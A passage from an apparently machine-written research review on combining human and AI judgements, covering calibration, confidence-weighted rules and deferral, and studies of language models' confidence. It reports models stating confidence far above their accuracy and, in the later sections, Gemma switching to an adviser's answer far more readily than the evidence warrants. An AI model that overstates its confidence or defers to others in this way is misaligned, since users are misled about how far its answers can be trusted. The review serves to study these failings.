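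where a_H and a_M measure the two members' ability. If ρ is zero, this has the same form as the formula for two people who fully share their signals. With the estimated correlations, it implies that a program with about 79% of a person's ability is as useful a partner as a second person of equal ability. A somewhat weaker program is less useful than the second person. In the experiments too, mixed pairs beat both pairs of people and pairs of programs only when the person and the program were fairly close in accuracy.

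Steyvers and colleagues also measured what confidence contributes by removing it from one or both members of each pair. The table shows the accuracy of the mixed pairs, averaged over the five programs. All four versions correct for mistakes that are typical of particular categories.

| Confidence used | Lowest noise | Highest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Both members' | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| Only the program's | 92.8% | 73.8% |
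| Only the person's | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| Neither | 90.1% | 67.4% |

The program's confidence contributed more than the person's, partly because the program gave a probability for each of the 16 categories, while the person gave one rating on a three-step scale.

### Learning the weights from past cases

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replace this model with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. For two options, the probability of the first is

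$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_H x_H+\beta_M x_M)}}$$

Each x is a member's confidence, positive if the member chose the first option and negative if the member chose the second. The weights β are those that best fit past cases with known answers, and a member whose confidence better predicts the correct answer gets a larger weight. A team can include more members by adding a term for each.

If an embolism is the first option, the doctor's x is −0.7 and the model's is +0.8. Suppose past cases gave the doctor a weight of 2 and the model a weight of 2.5, with β₀ equal to zero. The sum is −1.4 + 2.0 = 0.6, so the probability of an embolism is 65%. If the doctor had been more reliable than the model and the weights were 3 and 1.5, the sum would be −0.9 and the probability would be 29%.

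Fitted weights can correct for members who exaggerate their confidence or tend to make the same errors, both of which would distort a plain sum of log-odds, by giving those members less weight. However, the basic formula uses confidence rather than its log-odds, so a change from 50% to 59% counts as much as one from 90% to 99%. A member who reports 50% on a question with two options also still moves the sum, although that report is no evidence for either option.

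The table sets out what each rule needs and its result for the doctor's patient, using the first pair of regression weights.

| Rule | Input from the person | Input from past cases | Main assumption | Probability of embolism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | Answer, confidence | None | The two members' numbers are comparable | None given, but the team chooses embolism |
| Added log-odds | Answer, confidence | Base rate | Both are calibrated and their errors are unrelated | 63% |
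| Confusion matrix | Answer | Record of the person's errors | The model is calibrated and their errors are unrelated | 47% |
| Bayesian model | Answer, rating | Ability and correlation of both members | Hidden scores follow bell curves | Not calculated |
| Logistic regression | Answer, confidence | Weights | Evidence adds up with fixed weights | 65% |

Yáñez and colleagues tested the regression with language models on BrainBench, which tests the ability to predict the results of neuroscience studies. Each test case pairs the original abstract of a published paper with a version in which GPT-4 has changed the results, for example from "decreases" to "increases". The task is to pick the original. In an online study, 171 neuroscientists each judged three cases and rated their confidence with a slider. After exclusions, 503 judgements on 100 cases remained.

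Their machine partners were three sizes of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of language models. The researchers computed each version's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, and took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice instead of asking the model for an answer. The difference between the two perplexities served as the model's confidence, a form of token-probability confidence.

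Although the models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, adding a human judgement improved every team of one, two or three models. A person and a model also did better than two models. To test whether confidence was responsible, Yáñez and colleagues set every confidence value to 1, leaving only the answers and the fitted weights. Teams with a human then no longer reliably beat teams without one.

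The neuroscientists in this study were right more often when they were more confident. An earlier version under the same title (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports that they were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low, 67% when it was moderate and 82% when it was high. The models were also more accurate when their confidence was higher, and the cases that were hard for them differed from those that were hard for people.

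Yáñez and colleagues also tested confidence weighting on noisy photographs, using data from Steyvers and colleagues, and found no benefit. Adding people still improved every team of programs at the highest noise level, but these mixed teams did equally well with all confidence set to 1, and teams made up only of programs did better that way. Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to the programs' probabilities, which were mostly high and so barely distinguished one photograph from another. Steyvers and colleagues had found a clear benefit from confidence on these photographs, so the benefit seems to depend on the formula as well as the data.

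The BrainBench result is encouraging but narrow. It comes from 100 cases and three closely related models that are far behind current ones. Yáñez and colleagues chose models and test cases on which people and machines performed similarly, because when one partner is much better, the other can add little.

The models also never received the neuroscientists' answers, so their perplexities depended only on the two abstracts. The image-recognition programs likewise received only the photographs. All these gains therefore support weighting answers by solo confidence, but they do not show that the same formulas work with exposed confidence.

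### Why calibration alone is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed rules that take the members' calibrated probabilities on a yes-or-no question and return an answer. They call a rule reliable if the team is never less accurate than its worst member, whatever the set of cases. They prove that every reliable rule practically always follows the same member. Calibration alone therefore doesn't make it safe for a team to combine its members' answers by a fixed rule without studying how they err together.

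An example with 35 cases shows how a sensible rule can fail. Two members, A and B, each give a probability that the answer is yes.

| Cases | A's probability of yes | B's probability of yes | Truth | Members who are right | Answer under maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | Yes | Both | Yes |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | No | B | Yes |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | No | A | Yes |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes | Neither | No |

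A assigns "yes" a probability of 90% in 30 cases, and the truth is yes in 27 of them. A assigns it 40% in the other five, and the truth is yes in two. A is therefore perfectly calibrated, and so is B. Each member is right in 30 of the 35 cases. The maximum-confidence rule is right in only 27, because the more confident member, at 90%, is wrong in all six disagreements.

Two other familiar rules do no better. Averaging the two probabilities gives 65% in each disagreement, and adding log-odds with the correct base rate gives 55%, so both rules also give yes and are right 27 times. Always answering yes, with no knowledge of the cases, would be right 29 times.

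A's 90% confidence is calibrated across all the cases in which A reports it, but A is wrong in all three of those where B disagrees. Such disagreements are the only cases in which a rule that compares two members' confidence has to choose between their answers.

It is tempting to repair the rule by answering no whenever one member says 90% and the other 40%. This raises the score here to 33, but it fails on other cases. Consider the following 47:

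- In 18 cases A says 90%, B says 40% and the truth is yes.
- In two cases A says 90%, B says 0% and the truth is no.
- In 27 cases A says 0%, B says 40% and the truth is no.

With another 47 cases in which A and B are swapped, both members are again calibrated, and each is right in 74 of the 94 cases. The repaired rule is wrong in 36 cases, so it is right in at most 58.

Peng and colleagues prove the theorem by building such sets of cases for any rule. If a rule doesn't always follow member A, it overrules A for some combination of probabilities. They then construct a set of cases in which overruling A is a mistake, every member is calibrated, and the rule does worse than A and no better than any other member. They repeat this for each member and mix the sets, and on the mixture the rule does worse than every member.

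The theorem has one exception. If a calibrated member gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, the team can adopt that answer, because no further information could show it to be wrong. A team could therefore let one member decide and have the other correct only obvious mistakes. A confidence of 95% is not enough, because it may be far too high when the other member disagrees.

This result is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that confidence weighting usually fails. It is also about the number of correct answers, not the quality of the probabilities. Peng and colleagues note that, for squared error, averaging the members' probabilities is never worse than the worst member. In the 35 cases, each member has a Brier score of 0.111, and the average has a better one, 0.101, although it gives three fewer correct answers.

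To get a guarantee, a team needs to know something about how its members' errors are related. If the errors are independent given the truth, adding log-odds gives the correct probability, and choosing the more probable answer can't do worse on average than following either member. In the 35 cases, the errors aren't independent. Exactly one member is wrong whenever the truth is no, but if the errors were independent, both members would be right in about a quarter of those cases. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can generally ensure that a person and an algorithm err independently. Showing the person's answer to the model makes independence even less plausible.

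The alternative is to collect data on how the two members' errors are related. Someone with the table of 35 cases would know that the answer is yes when the members agree and no when they disagree, and would answer every similar case correctly. The data must include both members' answers and the correct answer for each case, so separate records of each member's accuracy are not enough.

The formula must also be flexible enough to capture the patterns in the data. The basic logistic regression, fitted to the 35 cases, gives yes a probability of about 59% whenever the two members disagree and is still right only 27 times, because a weighted sum cannot represent a pattern in which the correct answer depends on whether the members agree. Adding a term for the product of the two members' confidence would solve this. Yáñez and colleagues tried such terms on BrainBench and found no improvement,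 which suggests that the errors there did not follow this kind of pattern.

### How combining answers can spoil calibration

The theorem is about the accuracy of the team's answers, while Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, ask whether the team's probability stays calibrated. They start from the fact that calibration is always relative to some way of grouping cases. Someone who predicts the overall disease rate for every patient is calibrated for patients as a whole, and someone who predicts separate rates for smokers and non-smokers, each matching the actual rate, is calibrated for a finer grouping.

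In one analysis, the person and the model are each calibrated for their own grouping of cases, and the person reports only an answer. The best possible combination then provably stays calibrated for the model's groups but, under fairly general conditions, not for the person's.

Suppose a doctor can distinguish two equally common kinds of patient. Pneumonia is the right diagnosis for 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second. The model can't tell them apart, so it gives every patient a 75% probability of pneumonia, which is correct on average. The doctor diagnoses pneumonia in both kinds, so the formula receives identical inputs and returns 75% for everyone. That is too low for the first kind and too high for the second. In a simulation where the human and the model each had four groups, Nalisnick and colleagues found a calibration error of zero for the model's groups and 0.09 to 0.14 for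 the human's.

The confusion matrix loses the same information because it averages over every time a person gave the same answer. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting several predictions from the person or calibrating the model within the person's groups as well. If people can report their confidence accurately, using it could also preserve some of the lost information, as in the methods of Steyvers and colleagues and Yáñez and colleagues.

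The confusion-matrix method also counts evidence twice when the two members work from the same information, even if the model never sees the person's answer. Suppose the model has extracted all the relevant information from a patient's file and correctly puts the probability of an embolism at 80%. The doctor reads the same file and also diagnoses an embolism. With the record assumed earlier, she says "embolism" for 80% of patients who have one and for 10% of those with pneumonia, so the formula raises the probability to 97%. The true figure is still 80%, because she saw nothing in the file that the model had missed.

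Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this always happens when the model's probabilities are already ideal and the person's answers are informative. They therefore predict that improving the model's calibration can make the team worse when both members see the same information. They tested this on the noisy photographs by varying how extreme one model's probabilities were, and the best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. Kerrigan and colleagues had found that a calibrated model combined better than a badly overconfident or underconfident one, so the best setting may be near calibration but not exactly at it.

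A second experiment used photographs of skin lesions and simulated the human with other programs. When the simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion, the team did best with the best-calibrated image program. When the simulated human was a copy of the image program, the team was most accurate with the worst-calibrated version. Under these formulas, a person therefore contributes most by having information that the model lacks.

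### Deciding who answers

A team can use the model's confidence to decide who answers each case, instead of combining two probabilities. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives the best rule for a person whose confidence is the same in every case. Under this rule, the team finds the confidence level at which the model is as accurate as the person, then follows the model above that level and the person below it.

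The team's gain depends on the model's discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time on all kinds of cases. If a model is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, the team always follows it and is also right 80% of the time. Suppose another model is right 95% of the time on half the cases and 55% on the other half, and its confidence distinguishes the two halves. It is right only 75% of the time overall, but a team that follows it on the first half and the person on the second is right 85% of the time.

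Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used this approach to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. Several people judged each sentence without seeing the AI's verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. Replacing the AI's verdict with the human majority's wherever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower raised accuracy to 89.3%.

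The people handled 280 sentences under this rule and got 71.3% of them right, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably inflates it slightly, but the rule also did better than the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

In a broader test, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026) found almost no gain from combining answers. They asked people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, questions on science, long texts, factual claims and the detection of deception. The people and the model answered separately and stated their confidence, which the researchers recalibrated on part of the data. The researchers tried several thresholds and a version of the maximum-confidence rule. On 952 test questions, the model alone was right 68.9% of the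 time, the human majority 49.9%, and the combination 69.3%.

The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which limited the possible improvement. Choosing perfectly between the person and the model on each question would still have raised accuracy to about 78%. The rules achieved almost none of this gain because the model was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Recalibration could not fix this, just as it could not fix Ana's constant 70% confidence.

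Handing a case to one member leaves that member's calibration intact, but Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the component assigning the cases must be able to distinguish those on which the person is better. The more specialised the person's knowledge, the finer these distinctions must be. At the extreme, the component would need so much information about the person's judgement that the team might no longer need the person.

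Better calibration of the model can't make up for information that only the person has. For example, a doctor might be right 95% of the time about patients she has treated for years and 60% of the time about new ones, which averages 77.5% if she sees equal numbers of each. The model is right 80% of the time about both groups and can't tell which patients she knows. A system that sees only the patients' files will therefore always choose the model and be right 80% of the time. If it could see which patients she knew, it would be right 87.5% of the time. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining the two answers is a more natural approach than choosing one when the person knows a great deal that the model does not, because her answer then brings some of that knowledge into every decision.

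## How well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy when it answers alone

A model's confidence when it answers alone is the baseline for measuring social effects. If a model is 90% confident but right 70% of the time after a user agrees with it, it may be just as overconfident alone, in which case the user's agreement did not cause the gap.

### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

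Most models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%, but they tended to be underconfident on easy questions. For example, OpenAI's o3 got 98% of the reading questions from a college admission test right, with an average confidence of 76%.

These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval, a set in which only the difficulty varies. Each question gives an American's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which they will die and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider margin makes the same question easier.

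Official life tables supply the correct probability for every guess. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, it is

$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i\,q_i$$

where Sᵢ is the probability that the person lives to age i and qᵢ is the probability that someone who reaches that age dies at it. The researchers could therefore compare each stated confidence with the exact number the model should have given.

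When the margin was one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it was 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise, since confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy and so falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

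Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table compares them with the six ordinary chat models on LifeEval. Difficulty is the probability that the best possible guess would miss.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of the guess | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
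| Correlation of stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The two groups guessed about equally well, but the reasoning models' confidence tracked their accuracy much more closely. A model that stated the same confidence regardless of the margin would score about 10 points on the last row. Claude Haiku 3, a small Anthropic model from 2024, came very close to that, with an average confidence of 80%.

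Some models had probably memorised the life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of this in 71% of the answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a reasoning model and still had a calibration error of only 0.040, so memorisation can't fully explain the advantage of reasoning models. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers excluded answers with such signs.

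Reasoning models were not always well calibrated. In another of the six sets, the researchers showed models answers, 52% of which were correct, and presented each as the model's own. On average, o3 was 54% confident in the answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 was 96% confident.

The hard-easy effect complicates correcting a model's confidence before weighting it. Subtracting nine points from the model's confidence in every answer would make its average confidence match its average accuracy, but the model would still be overconfident on hard questions, where a partner is most needed, and would become more underconfident on easy ones.

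### Results on newer models

Newer models vary widely in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Guessing among the four options and always reporting 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models scored worse than guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.367.

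*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a study of question answering by AI agents, shows a similar contrast between leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In one condition, the 123 answers in this range averaged 98.5% confidence, but 83% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence ratings, and in that condition they roughly matched its accuracy. Under the maximum-confidence rule, which adopts the more confident party's answer, a person working with GPT-5.6 Sol would almost never win a disagreement, even when the model was wrong.

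The largest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each conjecture, then tried to prove or disprove it. The researchers removed unsuitable problems, which left 87. On average, the model gave itself a 61.7% chance of success, but it settled only nine (10.3%).

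| Stated probability | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The probabilities were far too high but still useful for choosing problems. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled 24% of the conjectures it rated at 75% or more, compared with 7% of the rest. These figures are imprecise because there were only nine successes. The design also encourages overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it rates most promising will tend to pick those it has overrated. Forecasting whether it can solve a problem is also a different task from judging an answer it has already given.

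Discrimination can be much better on other tasks. In a small medical test with 108 questions per model, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5 and 0.644 for the smaller GPT-5 nano. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly with an average confidence of 79%, so its discrimination could not be measured because there were no wrong answers to compare.

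### The same answer can get different confidence

All these numbers depend partly on how the researchers asked for them. Kim and Kang compared verbal confidence with token confidence, computing token probabilities for the same answers in different contexts. Verbal confidence, with an AUROC of 0.702, was the better signal when token confidence was computed after the bare question, but the worse one when it was computed after the prompt that had produced the answers. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same answers. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Asking for only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, was enough to put token confidence slightly ahead.

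The context also changed the direction of the error. After the bare question, average token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. After the full prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20. A correction fitted to one prompt therefore can't be used for another.

Kim and Kang tested verbal confidence by replacing the model's answer with one they had chosen and letting the model write only the probability. On trivia questions, the models gave the usual form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than another accepted form. Across all the datasets, they gave a correct answer only six points more than a plausible wrong one on average, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less. On questions the models had got wrong, they were about as confident in their own wrong answer as in the correct one. These were fairly small open models, with seven to nine billion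 parameters, so larger models may do better.

The response scale can affect how well a model's reported confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked Google's Gemma 4 to rate its confidence in its answers to difficult multiple-choice questions on two scales. On a scale from 0 to 100, it replied "100" more than 98% of the time, and the AUROC was 0.502, no better than chance. With ten verbal labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", the AUROC was 0.637.

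### Confidence as a sign of commitment

Kumaran mainly wanted to know what verbal confidence measures, if it separates right answers from wrong ones so poorly. In the first stage of the experiment, a model answered a question and then, in response to a separate prompt, rated its confidence in that answer. In the second, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or abstain. The first-stage prompts did not mention this choice.

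Kumaran had Gemma 3, Gemma 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 3 answer questions without reasoning first, then compared their verbal confidence with the token probability of the chosen option, corrected with a temperature fitted to other questions. Across two datasets, the AUROC for correctness was 0.53 to 0.65 for labelled verbal confidence and 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability.

The next table shows how well each measure predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would keep it. It covers SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Kumaran converted to multiple choice. All values are AUROCs.

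| Model | Verbal: answer is right | Verbal: model stands by it | Token: answer is right | Token: model stands by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

Verbal confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with differences in AUROC from 0.05 to 0.26. For token probability, the difference exceeded 0.05 in only two combinations. The pattern held when Kumaran removed the second prompt's warning that some questions had no correct option.

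If verbal confidence predicts which answers a model withholds better than it predicts which are correct, that doesn't by itself show that it measures something other than correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half its answers 60% confidence and half 80%, and withholds every answer at 60%. Its confidence predicts perfectly which answers it withholds, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, because many answers at 60% are right and some at 80% are wrong.

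Kumaran therefore looked at the part of verbal confidence that token probability doesn't explain. This part, called the residual, is the actual verbal confidence minus the value predicted by a straight line fitted to token probability. If the line predicts a verbal confidence of 80% for answers with a token probability of 70%, an answer that gets 90% has a residual of +10 points.

The residuals, the part of verbal confidence that token probability doesn't explain, were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones (median AUROC 0.49). In four of the eight combinations, they tended to be lower for right answers. This suggests that the extra points didn't reflect further evidence for the answer. The residuals did predict whether the model would stand by its answer (median AUROC 0.64). In the reverse analysis, the part of token probability that verbal confidence doesn't explain predicted both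 correctness (0.69) and whether the model would stand by its answer (0.63).

Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence includes a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence for the answer. Random error in the model's self-assessment could produce the same residuals if it also affected the model's later decision. Under either explanation, verbal confidence above what the token probability suggests is no reason to give the model's answer more weight in a team's decision.

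### Changing the model's decision from inside

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A simple classifier used the activations from just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt offering it the choice to abstain, to predict whether the model would later stand by its answer. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94, while the best classifier for correctness reached only about 0.66.

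Kumaran then ran a steering experiment to test whether activity related to verbal confidence affects that choice. To find a direction in which activations change as verbal confidence rises, Kumaran averaged the activations for the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence and subtracted the average for the 100 with the lowest. Kumaran found a direction for token probability in the same way, then removed the overlap between the two to leave a direction specific to verbal confidence.

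Kumaran pushed the model's activations along this direction while it decided whether to stand by its answers to 200 other questions or abstain. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Pushing along the direction specific to token probability also changed how often it abstained.

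The experiment shows that activity specific to verbal confidence can influence whether Gemma 4 commits to an answer. It doesn't show that stating a confidence causes the decision, and it covers only one model. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

### Reasoning models and the choice of signal

In reasoning models, verbal confidence also predicted decisions better than it predicted correctness. This held in 15 of 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, with a median difference of 0.16. The AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.54 to 0.78.

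Token probability is a less useful alternative here because a reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final one. Michael and colleagues point out that the probability of "C" is inflated once the model has written that the answer should be C. Kumaran tried to avoid this on some datasets by reading the probabilities shortly before the reasoning ended. Even so, verbal confidence discriminated better in four of the seven combinations with token probabilities available.

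The hard-easy effect appeared here too. Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration error of 0.011 on a dataset where it was right 94% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, it was right 32% of the time and its calibration error was 0.476.

### What weak discrimination costs a team

A model's confidence may mainly reflect how likely it is to keep its answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. If so, the maximum-confidence rule will favor the model's answer in disagreements for the wrong reason, even when no one has put pressure on the model.

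Suppose a model and a person are each right 75% of the time. The model has high confidence in half its answers and low confidence in the rest, and the person is equally accurate on both halves. The team uses the model's answer when the model's confidence is high and the person's answer otherwise.

| AUROC of the model's confidence | Model right when confident | Model right when unsure | Team right |
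|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.60 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 79% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 56% | 84% |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's verbal confidence was close to the middle row and its token probability was close to the bottom row. In this example, a team that used verbal confidence would miss more than half of the possible gain.

Learning the weights from past cases would not recover the loss. When Kumaran used token probability and verbal confidence together to predict correctness in the models that answered without reasoning, each verbal measure typically contributed only about 2% of the explained variation on its own. A fitted rule would therefore rely mainly on token probability.

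ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that companies often restrict access to token probabilities, which leaves verbal confidence as the only measure available from a single query. Teams can still ask the same question repeatedly, but this costs more and can mislead when the model makes the same mistake each time.

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six "decision models" that provide a probability for the option they select. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions had an AUROC of 0.895, and only 2.7% of the answers to which it gave a probability of at least 90% were wrong. For Solar Decide, another of the six, the figure was 10.8%, so a team would still have to check the probabilities on its own cases before using them as weights.

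## How a model changes its answer and confidence after seeing others' answers

As the doctor's case showed, a model can be right to lose confidence when someone disagrees with it. Detecting social contamination therefore requires comparing how much the model's confidence fell with how much it should have fallen, given the other party's reliability.

### How far advice should move a model

Suppose a model has to choose between two latitudes for a town, 16.8 and 25.3 degrees, and is 80% sure of 25.3. An adviser who gets 70% of such questions right then answers 16.8. If 25.3 is correct, the adviser had a 30% chance of giving this answer. If 16.8 is correct, the chance was 70%. Bayes' rule gives the model's new confidence in 25.3:

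$$p'=\frac{p\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-a)+(1-p)\,a}=\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7}=0.63$$

Here p is the model's solo confidence and a is the adviser's accuracy. The numbers are the same as for the doctor and the model in the chest pain case, so the result is again 63%. If the adviser agrees, a and 1 − a swap in the formula, and confidence rises to 90%. The table shows the final confidence that a model starting at 80% should have.

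| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence if the adviser disagrees | Confidence if the adviser agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% | 86% |
| 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 31% | 97% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The model's confidence falls by 17 points when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees with it and rises by only 10 points when the adviser agrees. Both changes are the same size in log-odds (0.85), so a model that loses more points after disagreement than it gains after agreement is not necessarily oversensitive to criticism.

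An ideal reasoner changes its answer when the adviser's accuracy (a) exceeds its own initial confidence (p), because the formula puts its new confidence in the original answer below 50% only in that case.

This calculation, like the sum of log-odds, assumes unrelated errors. Disagreement is stronger evidence against the model's answer when a question has more than two options. With four options, an adviser who is right 70% of the time and spreads the errors evenly picks any particular wrong option only 10% of the time. An adviser who disagrees with the model therefore had a 70% chance of giving that answer if it is right, and a 10% chance if the model's answer is right. The ratio is 7, compared with 2.3 for a question with two options.

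The accuracy of real users is rarely known, so *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, relies on the model's own probability estimates. It collects the model's estimates of how probable a claim is, how probable the new evidence would be if the claim were true or false, and how probable the claim is given the evidence. Bayes' rule is then used to calculate what the last estimate should have been from the others. This tests whether the model's estimates are consistent with each other, but not whether they reflect how accurate users are. A model that assumed its users were almost never wrong could adopt every user's answer and still pass.

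### Overreaction to disagreement

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared language models with this ideal in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 Google model that correctly answered about 76% of two-option questions about the latitudes of cities.

In the first turn, Gemma chose a latitude, and the researchers measured its confidence from token probabilities, corrected with a temperature fitted to other questions. In the second turn, Gemma saw the question again with a message about another language model, whose stated accuracy varied from 50% to 100%. This adviser agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer masked. The prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma then gave a final answer. It answered 2,000 questions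 for each of the 36 combinations of stated accuracy, type of advice, and whether its first answer was shown.

The researchers made up the adviser, so they could choose its answers freely. They could also hide Gemma's first answer from the prompt, leaving Gemma with no record of it, and still know how confident Gemma had been. This is impossible with people, who remember what they have just said. The researchers tracked Gemma's confidence in its first answer throughout, even if it switched to another.

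When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice and 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. At the average ratio, the model in the example, which starts at 80% and should drop to 63%, would drop to about 37%. Gemma changed its answer in 85% of the trials with opposing advice.

This probably understates the overreaction. The prompt described the adviser as a model trained on exactly the same dataset, so it would probably share some of Gemma's errors, and an ideal reasoner would have given its advice less weight than the formula does.

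Gemma almost always adopted the adviser's answer when its solo confidence was below a certain level, and rarely did when it was above that level. An ideal reasoner would also switch at a fixed level, but a far lower one.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which an ideal reasoner switches | Confidence below which Gemma switched more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
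| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The top row is the clearest evidence of social contamination. The prompt stated that the adviser's 50% accuracy was random chance, so the adviser's answer was worth no more than a coin toss, yet Gemma abandoned most answers in which it had less than 77% confidence. At a stated accuracy of 70%, Gemma switched as if the adviser were right 96% of the time.

### The pull of the model's own earlier answer

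Opposing advice changed Gemma's answer in 39% of trials when the prompt displayed its first answer, compared with 85% when it didn't. Displaying the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by an average of 21 points, although the model's own guess adds no new evidence about a town's latitude. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people.

Two experiments ruled out simple explanations for Gemma's bias toward an answer displayed as its own. In one, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the prompt displayed the wrong number as its earlier answer. Gemma changed this answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the prompt displayed its real answer, so it was not just copying. The other experiment used invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The bias remained, so it isn't caused by text in the prompt outweighing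 knowledge from training. It disappeared when the prompt attributed the displayed answer to a different language model.

The next table shows how far, in percentage points, final confidence in the first answer was above or below the ideal for Gemma 3 12B, a larger Gemma model and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| First answer | Advice | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | None | +0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
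| Hidden | Supporting | +5.1 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Hidden | Opposing | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Shown | None | +21.0 | +14.4 | +13.6 |
| Shown | Supporting | +9.0 | +6.9 | +4.7 |
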